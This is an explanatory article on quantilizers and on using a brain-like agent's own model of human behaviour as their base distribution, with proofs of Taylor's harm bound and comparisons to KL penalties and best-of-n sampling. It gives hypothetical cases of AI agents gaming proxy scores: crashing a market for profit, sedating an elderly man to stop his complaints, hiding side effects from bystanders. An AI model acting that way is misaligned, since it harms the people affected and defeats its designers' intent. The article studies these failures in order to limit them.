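# Quantilization with a Brain-Like Agent's Own Model of Human Behavior

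## What are quantilizers and brain-like agents, and why combine them?

A quantilizer is a proposed kind of AI agent that limits how hard it pursues its goal. It picks an action at random from the best-scoring fraction of a trusted source of actions, rather than always taking the highest-scoring one. Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, introduced the idea in the 2015 paper *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*. Brain-like AGI is a hypothetical artificial general intelligence (AGI) that learns and decides by principles similar to those of the human brain. Such an agent would have to learn how people behave, because people make up much of the world it deals with. Combining the two ideas means using what the agent has learned about people as the trusted source from which it draws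 its own actions.

### Proxy scores

Designers have to state an AI agent's goal in a form that a program can compute. They usually write a proxy score, which captures only part of what they want. MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, repeats the example from the abstract of Taylor's paper, in which an agent has the task of winning money on the stock market and no regard for whether it causes a crash. Profit is easy to measure, but the score leaves out other investors' savings, so damage to them is a hidden cost.

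The omission hardly matters for a weak agent. If it compares a few dozen ordinary trading strategies, none of which moves the market much, picking the most profitable one does no harm. A stronger agent might search through millions of strategies, including many that no trader has tried. One of them may be to bet on falling prices and then cause the fall. If that earns more than any honest strategy, a maximizer, which takes whatever action has the highest expected score, will choose it.

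*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's general description of the problem. When an objective depends on only some of the variables in a situation, an optimizer will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care a great deal about one of those. This happens because changes to the neglected variables don't affect the score, so the optimizer will accept any change to them in exchange for a slight gain in the score.

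Researchers call the result specification gaming. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a program that learns to play video games by trying to raise its score. If it finds a glitch that yields a very high score, it will exploit the glitch and ignore the rest of the game. A more capable learner is better at finding glitches, so greater ability can make it less likely to win as its programmers intended. People build such systems for this same inventiveness, because they want solutions they would not have found themselves.

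### Mild optimization and the quantilizer

One way to respond is to write better objectives. Another, which includes mild optimization, is to build agents that do limited damage when the objective is wrong. Taylor and colleagues describe the aim of mild optimization as a system that pursues its goal "without trying too hard" and stops once it has done pretty well.

A modest goal does not by itself produce modest behavior. A maximizer told to make only 1,000 paperclips could still use every resource it can reach to make sure that it had made 1,000 and that its sensors were working. If its designers add a penalty for side effects, it might work just as hard to keep bystanders from noticing anything. Some rough forms of mildness are in everyday use. Engineers stop training a model early so that it does not fit its data too closely, and game developers limit how deeply a chess program searches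 so that human players have a chance. Taylor and colleagues also remarked that many AI systems of their day were mild only because they were not capable of anything else, a safeguard that weakens as systems improve.

An older idea is satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for settling on an option that is good enough. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested it for AI agents and acknowledged its flaw. A threshold on the outcome doesn't restrict how the agent reaches it. If a clever system is asked for at least 1,234,567 paperclips with a 99.9% chance of success, the first plan it considers may be to make as many as physically possible, which would meet the threshold.

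Taylor's quantilizer adds a restriction of that kind. Besides the score, it needs a base distribution, which gives a probability for each action the agent might take. The designers trust this distribution in the sense that an action drawn from it at random will very probably be acceptable. In effect, the agent draws many actions from the distribution, ranks them by score, discards all but the top fraction q (the best 1%, say) and picks one of the rest at random. If q is 1, the agent discards nothing and imitates its base distribution. As q shrinks toward 0, the agent approaches a maximizer over the actions the distribution contains.

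Suppose the base distribution in the stock-market case is the behavior of human traders. The scheme that crashes the market may well rank first. But if traders hardly ever try it, it makes up only a tiny part of the top 1%, and the agent will most likely draw an ordinary good trade. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of agents, compares this to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. A random pick is very likely safe, but someone who selects as hard as possible by a faulty standard might end up choosing only among bad apples. Taylor also proved a limit on how much expected harm the selection can add.

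Quantilization is attractive because nobody has to foresee the particular loophole. MIRI gives the example of a system built to cure cancer that finds it can lower cancer rates by raising the rate of some other terminal illness. A designer could forbid that plan only after thinking of it, but a quantilizer is unlikely to adopt it as long as it is very improbable under the base distribution. Brilliant and harmless plans that no person would think of are just as improbable, and MIRI accepts that the method reduces the benefits of smarter-than-human systems along with the risks. MIRI describes a quantilizer based on human actions as a compromise between a human and a maximizer.

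All of this depends on having the right base distribution, and *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where a trusted one would come from. Taylor and colleagues consider this the main problem with quantilizers. A random draw from the base distribution has to be safe, and a random draw from its top 1% has to be good enough to do the job. Actions generated by pure chance would fail the second requirement, because almost none of them would add up to a competent plan. Human behavior is a more promising candidate, because people mostly do tolerable things and occasionally do them very well.

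### Brain-like AGI

The fullest account of brain-like AGI is *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, a series by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. It first appeared in 2022, and *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026) describes a substantial revision. The series supposes that someone will someday build an AGI that uses principles of learning and cognition similar to the brain's. Byrnes argues that the brain runs a version of model-based reinforcement learning that nobody has invented yet. In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards which actions to take. A model-based system also learns how the world works and uses that knowledge to predict the results of an action before taking it.

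The world model learns to predict what will happen. Byrnes places it largely in the cortex and holds that it learns from scratch, much as an artificial neural network starts with random settings and becomes useful only through training. The reward function is built in. In people, it marks pain as bad and eating when hungry as good, and Byrnes locates it around the hypothalamus and brainstem. He traces every human desire back to it, including the desire for justice. In an AGI, the programmers would write the reward function into the source code and could choose any function they liked. Byrnes illustrates the reward function's importance with MuZero, a game-playing program that learns by model-based reinforcement learning. If its reward function always returned zero, MuZero would produce random moves forever.

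The value function sits between these two. It is the agent's learned estimate of how much reward a thought, plan or situation will lead to. The agent needs it because the innate circuits are too simple to interpret its thoughts. An essay on Byrnes's work in the magazine Asterisk gives the example of a researcher who feels shame after making a mistake in front of an admired scientist. The innate circuits that produce the shame have no concept of a scientist or of admiration. Byrnes's solution is a large set of learned predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors. Each one learns to use the world model's activity to predict one particular response of the innate circuits. One of them predicts roughly how rewarding a thought is overall, and so serves as the value function.

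The parts work together in planning. Byrnes's earlier post, *Conservatism in neocortex-like AGIs*, uses the thought "I will put on a sock" as an example. Here, the agent has a body, cold feet, and a reward function that penalizes cold.

1. The world model assembles the plan from pieces it already has: finding the sock in the drawer, the motions of hand and foot, the way a sock stretches, the expectation of a warmer foot.
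2. The value function supplies a reward prediction for each piece. It has none stored for the plan as a whole, because the agent has met every piece many times but has never put on this sock in this place with this song in its head.
3. The agent merges the separate predictions into a single value. Byrnes is unsure how brains do this. An AGI's designers could choose a rule, anywhere from taking the lowest prediction among the pieces, through the average, to taking the highest.
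4. If the plan's value beats that of the alternatives, such as turning up the heating, the agent carries it out.
5. The foot warms up and reward arrives. Any gap between the reward the agent predicted and the reward it got corrects the value function, while surprises along the way (an empty drawer, for instance) correct the world model.

The predictions in the first step can also be about people. If someone is asleep beside the drawer, the world model may predict that opening it will wake them, just as it predicts that the sock will stretch. The human model is the part of the world model that makes predictions about people. In Byrnes's account, the designers would not have to build it in, because the agent would develop it while learning to predict everything else.

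The trouble with proxy scores returns in the fourth step, because the agent takes the plan with the highest value it can find, and its values derive from a reward function that somebody had to write. Byrnes argues in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* that the wrong reward function would produce an AGI callously indifferent to human welfare, and that nobody yet knows how to write the right one. He sees no principled difference between a clever solution the designer had not thought of and a loophole in the designer's specification, so a search that finds the first will also find the second. He grants that a language model asked to remove the memory leaks from a file will seldom do so by deleting all the code. But he attributes this to language models learning chiefly by imitating human text, and does not expect it to carry over to an agent that learns from reward.

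It is unsettled how well the theory describes actual brains. An essay in Asterisk calls it far from validated in its details but finds support for it in neuroscience. For example, a 2023 study of the mouse brain found a disproportionate number of distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, which fits the idea that intricate innate circuits train a fairly uniform learner. Byrnes expects most evolutionary psychologists to reject learning from scratch, since they hold that the cortex has innate specialized modules. This dispute matters less for AI design than for biology, because programmers could build an agent on this plan even if the brain turned out to work differently.

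Nobody has built a brain-like agent that amounts to an AGI. As of December 2026, the strongest AI systems are language-model agents, which often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. One community of researchers expects a different design, brain-like AGI, to go further. Byrnes guesses that superintelligent brain-like AGI is 5 to 25 years away, but adds that it could be more or less. If language models turn out to be sufficient for AGI, as many AI researchers believe, then his model of the brain has little relevance to AI safety, according to Asterisk.

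### The proposal

Work on quantilizers pointed toward a learned model of human behavior from the start. MIRI illustrated Taylor's base distribution with a set of actions weighted by how likely a human is to perform them. No one can write such a list by hand, so a machine would have to learn it. *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective*, a technical post about blending imitation with maximizing, passes on a colleague's suggestion to train an estimate of the actions a human would take and use it as the base. Learning this estimate well is a research problem in itself. Taylor and colleagues listed faithfully imitating people on difficult tasks as a separate topic from mild optimization, with its own open questions.

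A brain-like agent would have a head start because it would learn some model of people anyway. In *Solving the whole AGI control problem, version 0.0001*, Byrnes (2021) considered whether an AGI could be given humanlike empathy, and worried that it might bypass the empathy. He thinks people can switch off their built-in simulation of someone else's feelings and use general reasoning to build a separate model of that person from scratch, and that an AGI could presumably do the same. Byrnes saw this as a weakness in the plan, but a detached, accurate model of what people do is what a quantilizer lacks.

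Suppose such an agent has to keep an elderly man warm, and its proxy score rises when he makes fewer complaints of cold. A maximizer might discover that sedating him stops the complaints. A quantilizer would use its human model to generate actions a person in its position might take, such as fetching socks or a blanket, or filling a hot-water bottle. It would rank these with its value function and pick at random among the best. Sedation would score very well, but it would almost never be among the candidates because hardly any caregiver would do it. The scheme assumes that a model that predicts people can also supply actions for the agent itself, which is a further step beyond prediction.

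No known paper or post proposes exactly this combination. It draws on separate works, chiefly Taylor's on quantilizers and Byrnes's on brain-like agents. Byrnes proposes a different method, which he calls conservatism, to reduce the optimization pressure on an imperfect set of goals. It applies the most cautious rule at the third step of the sock example, under which any one part of a plan can rule it out. The agent therefore acts only on plans that seem good in all respects, and does nothing by default. Conservatism relies on the agent's own values to identify bad plans, whereas a quantilizer relies on bad plans being rare among people.

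Both methods give up some capability in exchange for safety. Byrnes thinks such trade-offs are unavoidable and expects AGIs to have several dials that run from safer and less capable to more capable and less safe. He adds that a dial is useless in practice if it sacrifices nearly all of an agent's capability for a tiny amount of safety. This condition applies to the fraction q as much as to his own proposal.

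## What does a quantilizer guarantee, and why?

A quantilizer guarantees a limit on expected harm. If an agent picks at random from the best 1% of what people do, its expected hidden harm is at most 100 times that of a random human action, even if nobody knows what that harm is. The proof takes a few lines of arithmetic. Taylor also proved that no other rule gives a stronger guarantee when the designers know only the average hidden harm of human actions. Both results assume that actions may be much worse than they look but not much better, which is doubtful for an agent with large effects on the world.

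### The definition

Write D(a) for the probability of an action a under the base distribution and U(a) for its expected proxy score. The designers choose a fraction q, greater than 0 and at most 1. The threshold M is the lowest score such that the actions scoring above it have a total probability of at most q under D. The quantilizer then picks action a with probability Q(a), as follows:

- If a scores above M, Q(a) = D(a)/q.
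- If a scores below M, Q(a) = 0.
- Actions that score exactly M share whatever probability is left.

Dividing by q makes the probabilities add up to 1 again after the agent has discarded the rest.

Ties need their own rule because a group of equally good actions can straddle the cutoff. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, puts tied actions in an arbitrary order. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), they share the remainder in proportion to their probabilities under D. Let p be the total probability under D of the actions above M, and t that of the actions exactly at M. With proportional sharing, a tied action gets

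Q(a) = (D(a)/t) × (q − p)/q.

The agent that has to keep an elderly man warm can serve as an example, with invented numbers and q = 0.1.

| Action | Probability among caregivers, D(a) | Proxy score, U(a) | Probability for the quantilizer, Q(a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sedate him | 0.001 | 10 | 0.01 |
| Turn up the heating | 0.049 | 8 | 0.49 |
| Fill a hot-water bottle | 0.15 | 6 | 0.375 |
| Make a hot drink | 0.05 | 6 | 0.125 |
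| Fetch a blanket | 0.75 | 3 | 0 |

Sedation and heating take up 0.05 of the 0.1 that the agent keeps. The hot-water bottle and the hot drink are tied, so they share the other 0.05. The bottle gets three times as much of it as the drink because caregivers fill bottles three times as often as they make drinks. The quantilizer sedates the man one time in a hundred, whereas a maximizer would do it every time.

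### The bound on hidden cost

No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under D:

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

The two sides are equal for an action above M, and the left side is zero for an action below M. For ties, M is the lowest score that meets its definition, so the actions at or above M have a total probability, p + t, of at least q. This means q − p is at most t. Replacing q − p with t in the formula for ties therefore cannot make the result smaller, and it gives D(a)/q.

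The limit on cost follows directly. Let c(a) be the hidden cost of an action, and suppose it is never negative. Multiply both sides of the inequality by c(a) and add up over all actions:

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ D(a)c(a)/q = E_D[c]/q.

Here E_Q and E_D are averages over actions drawn from the quantilizer and from the base distribution. The multiplication step requires costs to be non-negative, because multiplying by a negative number would reverse the inequality. The proof assumes nothing else about the cost, so the designers don't need to know which actions are harmful or why. In MIRI's summary, the expected cost of a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times that of its base distribution, and the expected cost of a 0.01-quantilizer is at most 100 times.

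If sedation has a hidden cost of 50 points and the other actions have none, a random caregiver's average hidden cost is 0.001 × 50 = 0.05. The quantilizer's is 0.01 × 50 = 0.5, ten times as much. This increase reaches the limit because the only harmful action scores above the threshold.

The same inequality limits the chance of a disaster. If a disastrous plan has a cost of 1 and every other plan has a cost of 0, the expected cost is the probability of disaster. If one human plan in a million is disastrous and q = 0.01, the chance that the quantilizer picks a disastrous plan is at most one in ten thousand. It reaches that limit only if every disastrous plan scores in the top 1%. If half of them do, the chance is one in twenty thousand, and if none do, it is zero.

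The limit gives no protection when q is as small as the base rate of disaster. If both are one in a million, every action the agent keeps could be disastrous. The limit also applies only to a single draw. Risk can accumulate over repeated draws, and actions that are harmless individually can be harmful in combination.

### Why no other rule promises more

Suppose the designers know that a random human action has an average hidden cost of k, and know nothing else about the cost except that it is never negative. To find the worst case for some decision rule S, imagine an opponent who sees the rule and then decides where the cost falls, subject to that average. The opponent should load all of it onto the action whose probability S has raised most, relative to D. Call this action a*. The opponent sets c(a*) = k/D(a*) and makes everything else free. The average under D is still k, but the expected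 cost under S is

k × S(a*)/D(a*).

So the worst case for any rule depends only on its largest ratio of S(a) to D(a).

Now let the designers decide that they will accept a ratio of at most 1/q. Each action can then receive a probability of up to D(a)/q. To get the highest expected score within these limits, give the best action its full allowance, then the next best, and continue until the probabilities add up to 1. This happens when the chosen actions have a total probability of q under D, and the result is the quantilizer. In symbols, Q gives the highest E_S[U] of any rule S that satisfies

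E_S[c] ≤ E_D[c]/q for every cost function c ≥ 0.

Any rule whose largest ratio is 1/q has the same worst-case cost as the quantilizer, k/q, and its expected score is no higher. Some quantilizer therefore always gives the best guarantee.

The proof also shows why the agent has to choose at random. An agent that always took the plan at the 95th percentile would give that plan a probability of 1. When there are many possible plans, each has a tiny probability under D, so the ratio would be enormous. Sampling between the 85th and 95th percentiles, to leave out the strangest plans at the very top, gives a ratio of 10, the same as sampling from the top 10%, but with lower scores. This would be an improvement only if the designers knew that harm was concentrated at the top, and the theorem assumes that they have no such knowledge.

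An action that never occurs under D is even worse, because the opponent can give it any cost without changing the average. Carey points out that this affects many methods that mix imitation with optimization. Some of them add a bonus for humanlike behavior to the score and then choose the action with the highest total. If the possible actions form a continuum, each one has probability zero under D, so a rule that picks one action has no worst-case limit on cost, even with the humanlike bonus.

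The best q maximizes the guaranteed performance, E_Q[U] − k/q, which is the expected score minus the worst-case hidden cost. Lowering q raises both the score and the worst-case cost. In the caregiving example, with k = 0.05, pure imitation (q = 1) guarantees 3.80 points. The guarantee rises to 6.21 at q = 0.25 and 7.04 at q = 0.05, then falls to −40 at q = 0.001, where the agent always sedates the man. The best choice is q = 0.05, where the agent sedates him one time in fifty. Designers who find that intolerable are implicitly putting the cost of sedation above 50 points, which means a larger k and therefore a larger q. If all actions had the same score, imitation would be best, because selection would add risk without raising the score.

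More recent work applies similar reasoning to trained AI systems. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) treats reward hacking (also called specification gaming) as a contest between the system and an adversarial reward function. It derives a formula for that function. Systems trained this way did better in the worst case than those trained with ORPO, an earlier method.

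### Hidden benefits

A proxy score can leave out good effects as well as bad ones, so Carey generalized the problem by writing an action's true performance as U(a) + I(a), where I(a) is the unstated part of the objective. The only assumption about people is that the average of I under D is at least −k. This reflects the idea that a teacher who leaves something out of the instructions must show it in the demonstrations. Carey asked which rule has the best worst case under different limits on I. In the table, b is a positive number, and the maximizer can choose any available action, including ones that people never take.

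| Limit on the unstated part, I | Quantilizer's guarantee (q below 1) | Imitator's guarantee | Maximizer's guarantee | Best guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never above b | E_Q[U] − k/q − b(1 − q)/q | E_D[U] − k | None | Quantilizing, with a suitable q |
| Never below −b | E_Q[U] − b | E_D[U] − k | max U − b | Imitating or maximizing, whichever is higher |
| No limit either way | None | E_D[U] − k | None | Imitating |

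In Taylor's setting, I never rises above zero, so b = 0. If b is positive, the guarantee still holds but is weaker. The shifted cost b − I(a) is never negative and averages at most k + b under D. The quantilizer can raise that average to at most (k + b)/q, and subtracting b gives the expression in the table. With k = 1 and q = 0.01, the quantilizer's average loss to hidden effects is at most 100 points when b = 0, but could reach 1,090 when b = 10. The guarantee weakens because human behavior can look acceptable on average when hidden benefits make up for hidden harms, and selection might keep the harms while discarding the benefits.

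If I has a floor but no ceiling, quantilizing is never the best choice. The opponent can make every action the quantilizer keeps as bad as the floor allows, which is a loss of b, and keep the average under D acceptable by placing a large benefit on the discarded actions. A maximizer loses no more than b and has a higher score. The designers may as well maximize if they can tolerate losing b, and should imitate if they can't.

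If neither harms nor benefits are limited, any departure from D can be ruinous. A rule that differs from D must make at least one action more common and another less common. The opponent can assign an enormous harm to the first and a benefit to the second, so that they cancel out under D but not under the new rule. In the example, the quantilizer never fetches a blanket. Perhaps fetching one is how caregivers notice that the man has stopped eating. If the score omits that benefit, the agent gives it up without any sign that something is wrong.

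The right assumption depends on the task. For a narrow job with limited consequences, it may be reasonable to assume that no ordinary action has a huge hidden benefit. This is harder to believe for an autonomous agent whose decisions affect many people over a long time. Everyday human actions set off long chains of consequences, some very good and some very bad, and a highly capable agent might predict which are which. MIRI reports Taylor's own finding that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. The average harm from human actions is then large, even if an equal amount of good offsets it, so limiting expected harm to 100 times that average offers little protection.

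These worst cases can occur only if the hidden effects are related to the score. If the two were unrelated, the top-scoring 1% of human actions would have the same average hidden effect as human actions in general, and the quantilizer would lose nothing. Designers would need evidence that the two are unrelated, because the theorems don't show this. Carey concludes that quantilization has useful theoretical guarantees only when hidden benefits have an upper limit, but thinks it may help more widely in practice. Carey also tested it in three simulated environments.

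### Divergence penalties

Developers of language models already use a related restraint. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a model learns to produce answers that score well with a reward model, a learned proxy for people's preferences. Developers commonly subtract from the score a penalty for moving away from the original model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The KL divergence is the average, over the new model's outputs, of the logarithm of each output's new probability divided by its old one. The best solution under this penalty multiplies D(a) by a factor that grows exponentially with the score, with no cutoff, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

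A quantilizer limits the largest ratio instead of the average logarithm of the ratio. The logarithm of the largest ratio is called the Rényi divergence of infinite order, and for a quantilizer it is at most log(1/q). If there are no ties at the threshold, every action the agent might choose has the same ratio, 1/q, so the KL divergence is also log(1/q).

The two kinds of limit treat rare disasters very differently. If q is again 0.01 and one human plan in a million is disastrous, the quantilizer's KL divergence is the natural logarithm of 100, about 4.6, and its chance of disaster is at most one in ten thousand. Another policy could choose disastrous plans 38% of the time, leave the relative frequencies of all other plans unchanged, and still have a KL divergence just under 4.6. KL divergence allows this because it depends on the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability and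 the human one, so even a very large ratio on a rare action adds relatively little. Whether an optimized policy would do this depends on how highly the disasters score.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty can fail when the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are not very rare. Some policies can then get arbitrarily high reward under the penalty and yet be no more useful than the original model. If the errors are light-tailed, loosening the penalty increases usefulness without limit. The reward models measured in the paper were consistent with light tails, but the paper warns that future sources of reward may not be. The quantilizer's bound holds for either kind of tail, provided the average hidden cost under D is finite.

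The reward gained from selection is also limited. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves that the average reward can rise by at most σ√(2 × KL) if rewards under the original model have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, where σ measures their spread. For a quantilizer with q = 0.01, this limit is about 3σ. Doubling it to 6σ requires lowering q to one in a hundred million, which raises the limit on hidden cost from 100 times the human average to 100 million times. Under these conditions, a moderately small q captures much of the available gain, and lowering q further increases risk far faster than reward.

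### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling draws n options from a distribution and takes the one with the highest score. It is common in language-model work and easier to run than an exact quantilizer, because nobody has to find the threshold. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give its exact probabilities. Let F be the chance that a random draw from D scores no higher than action a, and G the chance that it scores strictly lower. If no two actions have the same score, then F − G = D(a), and best-of-n picks a with probability

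Fⁿ − Gⁿ.

This expression factors into F − G times a sum of n terms, each at most 1, so the probability is at most n × D(a). The same bound holds for a quantilizer with 1/q = n. Taking the best of ten draws therefore multiplies the expected hidden cost by at most ten.

By the optimality theorem, best-of-n's expected score can't be higher than that of a quantilizer with q = 1/n, and it is usually a little lower. For n = 10, the best of the ten draws averages about the 91st percentile of D, while a quantilizer with q = 0.1 samples evenly from the top tenth and averages the 95th. For n = 100, the figures are about 99.0 and 99.5. Best-of-n averages lower because it occasionally draws a poor batch and has to return a mediocre option, while the quantilizer always samples from the top 1/n of D.

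Best-of-n does better, however, when the two methods are compared by KL divergence. Beirami and colleagues proved that the divergence of best-of-n is at most log(n) − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.4 for ten draws. A quantilizer with the same divergence would have a q of about 0.25 and would average only the 88th percentile. Neither method is better in general, but the quantilizer is the right choice for designers who worry about hidden costs and know only the average of those costs.

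Designers who know something different about the errors should use a different rule. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) assume a known limit on the reward model's average squared error on answers drawn from the original language model. They prove that best-of-n can do as well as any method, but only if n is well chosen and the original model meets a strict condition on how well it covers good answers. Beyond a critical n, the true performance of best-of-n declines. Their alternative method in effect penalizes the average ratio of new to old probabilities, whereas a quantilizer limits the largest ratio. The alternative achieves the best possible guarantee, and drawing more samples does not make it worse.

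*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that, under mild conditions, the true reward either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once as selection by the proxy gets stronger. If it rises to a peak, further selection lowers it. The quantilizer's bound limits how bad the outcome can be past the peak, but the designers can't use it to find the peak.

### Is a quantilizer a maximizer with a short output?

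One objection is that quantilizers add nothing new, because a quantilizer is equivalent to a maximizer that can output only log₂(1/q) bits, or between six and seven bits for q = 0.01. This argument relies on a base distribution in which a strategy that takes n bits to write down has a probability of roughly 1 in 2ⁿ, as it would if the agent typed programs at random. Under that assumption, each kind of agent can match the other's score, give or take a fixed number of bits.

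1. Take the best strategy that fits in n bits. It has a probability of about 1 in 2ⁿ, so a quantilizer with a slightly smaller q keeps only strategies that score at least as well.
2. Now take a quantilizer with q = 1/2ⁿ. A fixed pseudorandom generator can list strategies as if it were drawing them from the base distribution. About one in every 2ⁿ entries belongs to the top fraction q, so the first such entry should turn up after about 2ⁿ places. Writing down its position takes about n bits. A maximizer with that many bits, plus a few to specify the generator, can name it and score as well as the quantilizer's threshold.

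One critic judged quantilizers a failure because researchers had already considered restricting an AI's output and found it an unsatisfactory safeguard.

The objection is strong when the base distribution is random. Competent plans are then so rare that a household robot would need an astronomically small q to make a cup of coffee. A q that small corresponds to a long output, and a maximizer with that much output could write a dangerous program. A random distribution doesn't make dangerous programs rarer than useful ones of the same length.

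The same number of bits has much less effect when the base distribution is human. Suppose people operating the robot by joystick manage to make coffee about half the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.25 that imitates them would always succeed, as long as the score ranks successful attempts above failed ones. The equivalent maximizer has two bits of output, which it can use only to choose among four attempts by the imitator. The imitator determines the rest of the robot's behavior. This is best-of-n sampling with n = 4. It fails only when all four attempts fail, about 6% of the time, and it makes no attempt more than four times as likely as it was among people.

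So the equivalence also holds for human behavior, but in that case the quantilizer's bound applies to the short-output maximizer too. The equivalence covers only what the two agents choose, though, and they might still work differently. A powerful maximizer with a two-bit output could look for ways to affect the world other than through that output, which a program that only ranks samples would not do.

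## Can a model that predicts people be made to choose the agent's actions?

A brain-like agent's human model can't serve as a base distribution as it stands, because it predicts what other people will do, while a quantilizer needs probabilities for actions the agent itself could take. Designers would have to find these predictions inside the world model, put the agent in the person's place, and adapt the actions to a body that may be nothing like a person's. This looks feasible when the agent acts through the same channel as the people it predicts, such as a keyboard. Physical action is harder, and the partial successes so far come from systems that are not brain-like. A language model needs no such conversion for text, so it is the main alternative to the agent's own human model.

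### Prediction and imitation

In a language model, predicting and acting are almost the same operation. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of mostly human-written text. To write, it picks a token according to its own predictions, adds that token to the text and repeats. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, calls this a "magical transmutation of observations into behavior". If the letter "a" came next in the training text, the model becomes more likely to write "a" in the same context. The model's predictions of human text already assign a probability to each possible next token, so designers can use them as a base distribution for producing text without further work.

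Brains predict other people's behavior in a different format from the one they use to act. When someone listens to a friend, their brain predicts sounds, but when they reply, it sends motor commands to the larynx and tongue. Similarly, an onlooker sees a hand reaching into a drawer as a pattern of light, while the person reaching produces the movement through muscle commands. Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, argues that there is no straightforward mechanical way to turn such predictions into actions, whereas a language model can write the token it predicts. Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to have this division too, and therefore not to do the kind of imitation learning that language models do.

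People do copy one another. *Foom & Doom 2* attributes this to a desire that comes, however indirectly, from the reward function. Someone may take up skateboarding because a person they admire does it, or avoid it because a person they despise does it. One critic doubted that reward explains all such learning, since infants seem to pick up object permanence (the understanding that hidden things still exist) without choosing to. Byrnes replied that he was explaining why people copy behavior, not how they come to understand the world.

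That distinction allows an agent to predict people very well and never act like them. In another exchange, Byrnes gave the example of Alice, who hears Bob make a remark. Being able to predict what Bob would say in a given situation is useful to her, but a module that made her repeat the remark by reflex would probably interfere with her learning. A brain-like agent would be in Alice's position. In the example of the elderly man who is cold, its human model might predict a 75% chance that a caregiver entering the room will fetch a blanket, but that prediction doesn't make the agent fetch a blanket 75% of the time.

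### Finding the human model

Because a brain-like agent learns its world model from scratch, the model's contents have no labels. In 2021 Byrnes imagined looking inside one and finding millions of entries, each recording something like "entry 98739 tends to come before entry 24567982". If the agent has learned from online video, these entries cover people, bouncing balls and trucks digging holes. Someone has to pick out the part that means "a person deliberately doing something". Byrnes considered this a hard problem, partly because nobody knows what form that part would take. The world model might represent a person as a single unit, or have separate entries for a person at different moments, or for different drives within one person.

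Interpretability tools, which researchers use to work out what goes on inside a trained network, might find a concept of deliberate action in a brain-like world model, but there is no such AGI to try them on. Byrnes described showing an AGI the word "deception" and noting which entries became active, then doing the same with a video of Alice deceiving Bob. The entries common to both might be its concept of deception. He had no strong argument that this would succeed or fail, and he didn't see how anyone could tell. The tools have since improved. In 2024, Anthropic researchers located a pattern of activity for the Golden Gate Bridge in the language model Claude. When they amplified it, the model brought up the bridge in answer to unrelated questions.

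A quantilizer needs more than the concept. It needs the range of things a person might do next and the probability of each. Designers could estimate these without taking the world model apart, by giving it a scene with a caregiver, running its predictions forward a thousand times and counting what she does. But each run would consist of imagined sights and sounds, and something would still have to decide what action they showed. *Foom & Doom 2* refers to an exercise by the researchers Owain Evans and Jacob Steinhardt, who show a frame from a movie and ask what actions are being performed. There is usually more than one correct answer. The same few seconds in the man's living room could count as lifting a cup, helping him drink or giving him tablets.

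The level of detail in the base distribution affects safety. Suppose caregivers give the man tablets 10% of the time, and one time in a hundred the tablet is a needless sedative. Sedation then has a probability of 0.001. If the base distribution contains only "give him tablets" and the agent chooses the tablet by its proxy score, it will choose the sedative every time. Sedation becomes a hundred times as likely even at q = 1, where a quantilizer is supposed to only imitate. The limit on hidden cost holds only if the base distribution describes actions in enough detail to separate the harmful ones from the harmless ones, because the agent's own search will choose any details left open.

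Programmers might avoid having to search for the agent's human model by building one in from the start, which could say that humans exist and pursue goals with certain typical errors. Byrnes saw two ways this could go wrong. The agent might apply the built-in model to teddy bears, or it might ignore that model when dealing with people and build a better one from its own entries, as it would for any complicated machine. In the second case, the designers would be sampling from a crude model of people while the agent's real knowledge of them was stored elsewhere.

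### From "Alice does X" to "I do X"

Even if the designers find the forecasts, these describe what other people will do, and the agent has to choose its own actions. Byrnes described a version of this problem in 2021, named it the first-person problem, and had no solution to it. It is easy to collect videos in which Alice manipulates Bob and label them as bad. But the agent needs to learn that its own manipulation of Bob is bad, and it could disapprove of Alice's conduct while approving of its own without contradiction. Labeling the agent's own actions would solve the problem, but someone would first have to catch it manipulating people.

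A reader suggested that an agent might notice that it resembles Alice and apply the same judgment to itself. Byrnes thought it wouldn't do so by default. He pointed out that someone can think it's good for spiders to eat flies, and can even take the spider's perspective, without wanting to eat flies.

The quantilizer's version of the problem is easier because the agent has to acquire only people's options, not their values. An example in *Foom & Doom 2* suggests that ordinary learning would provide these options. An observer with no social instincts sees Ahmed wait in line and then get ice cream. The observer learns that they could stand in that line too, and what would happen if they did, but they would want to stand there only as a way to get ice cream. Byrnes uses the example to show how little an agent's goals change when it watches people. This isn't a drawback for a quantilizer, because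 its sampling rule replaces the wish to imitate.

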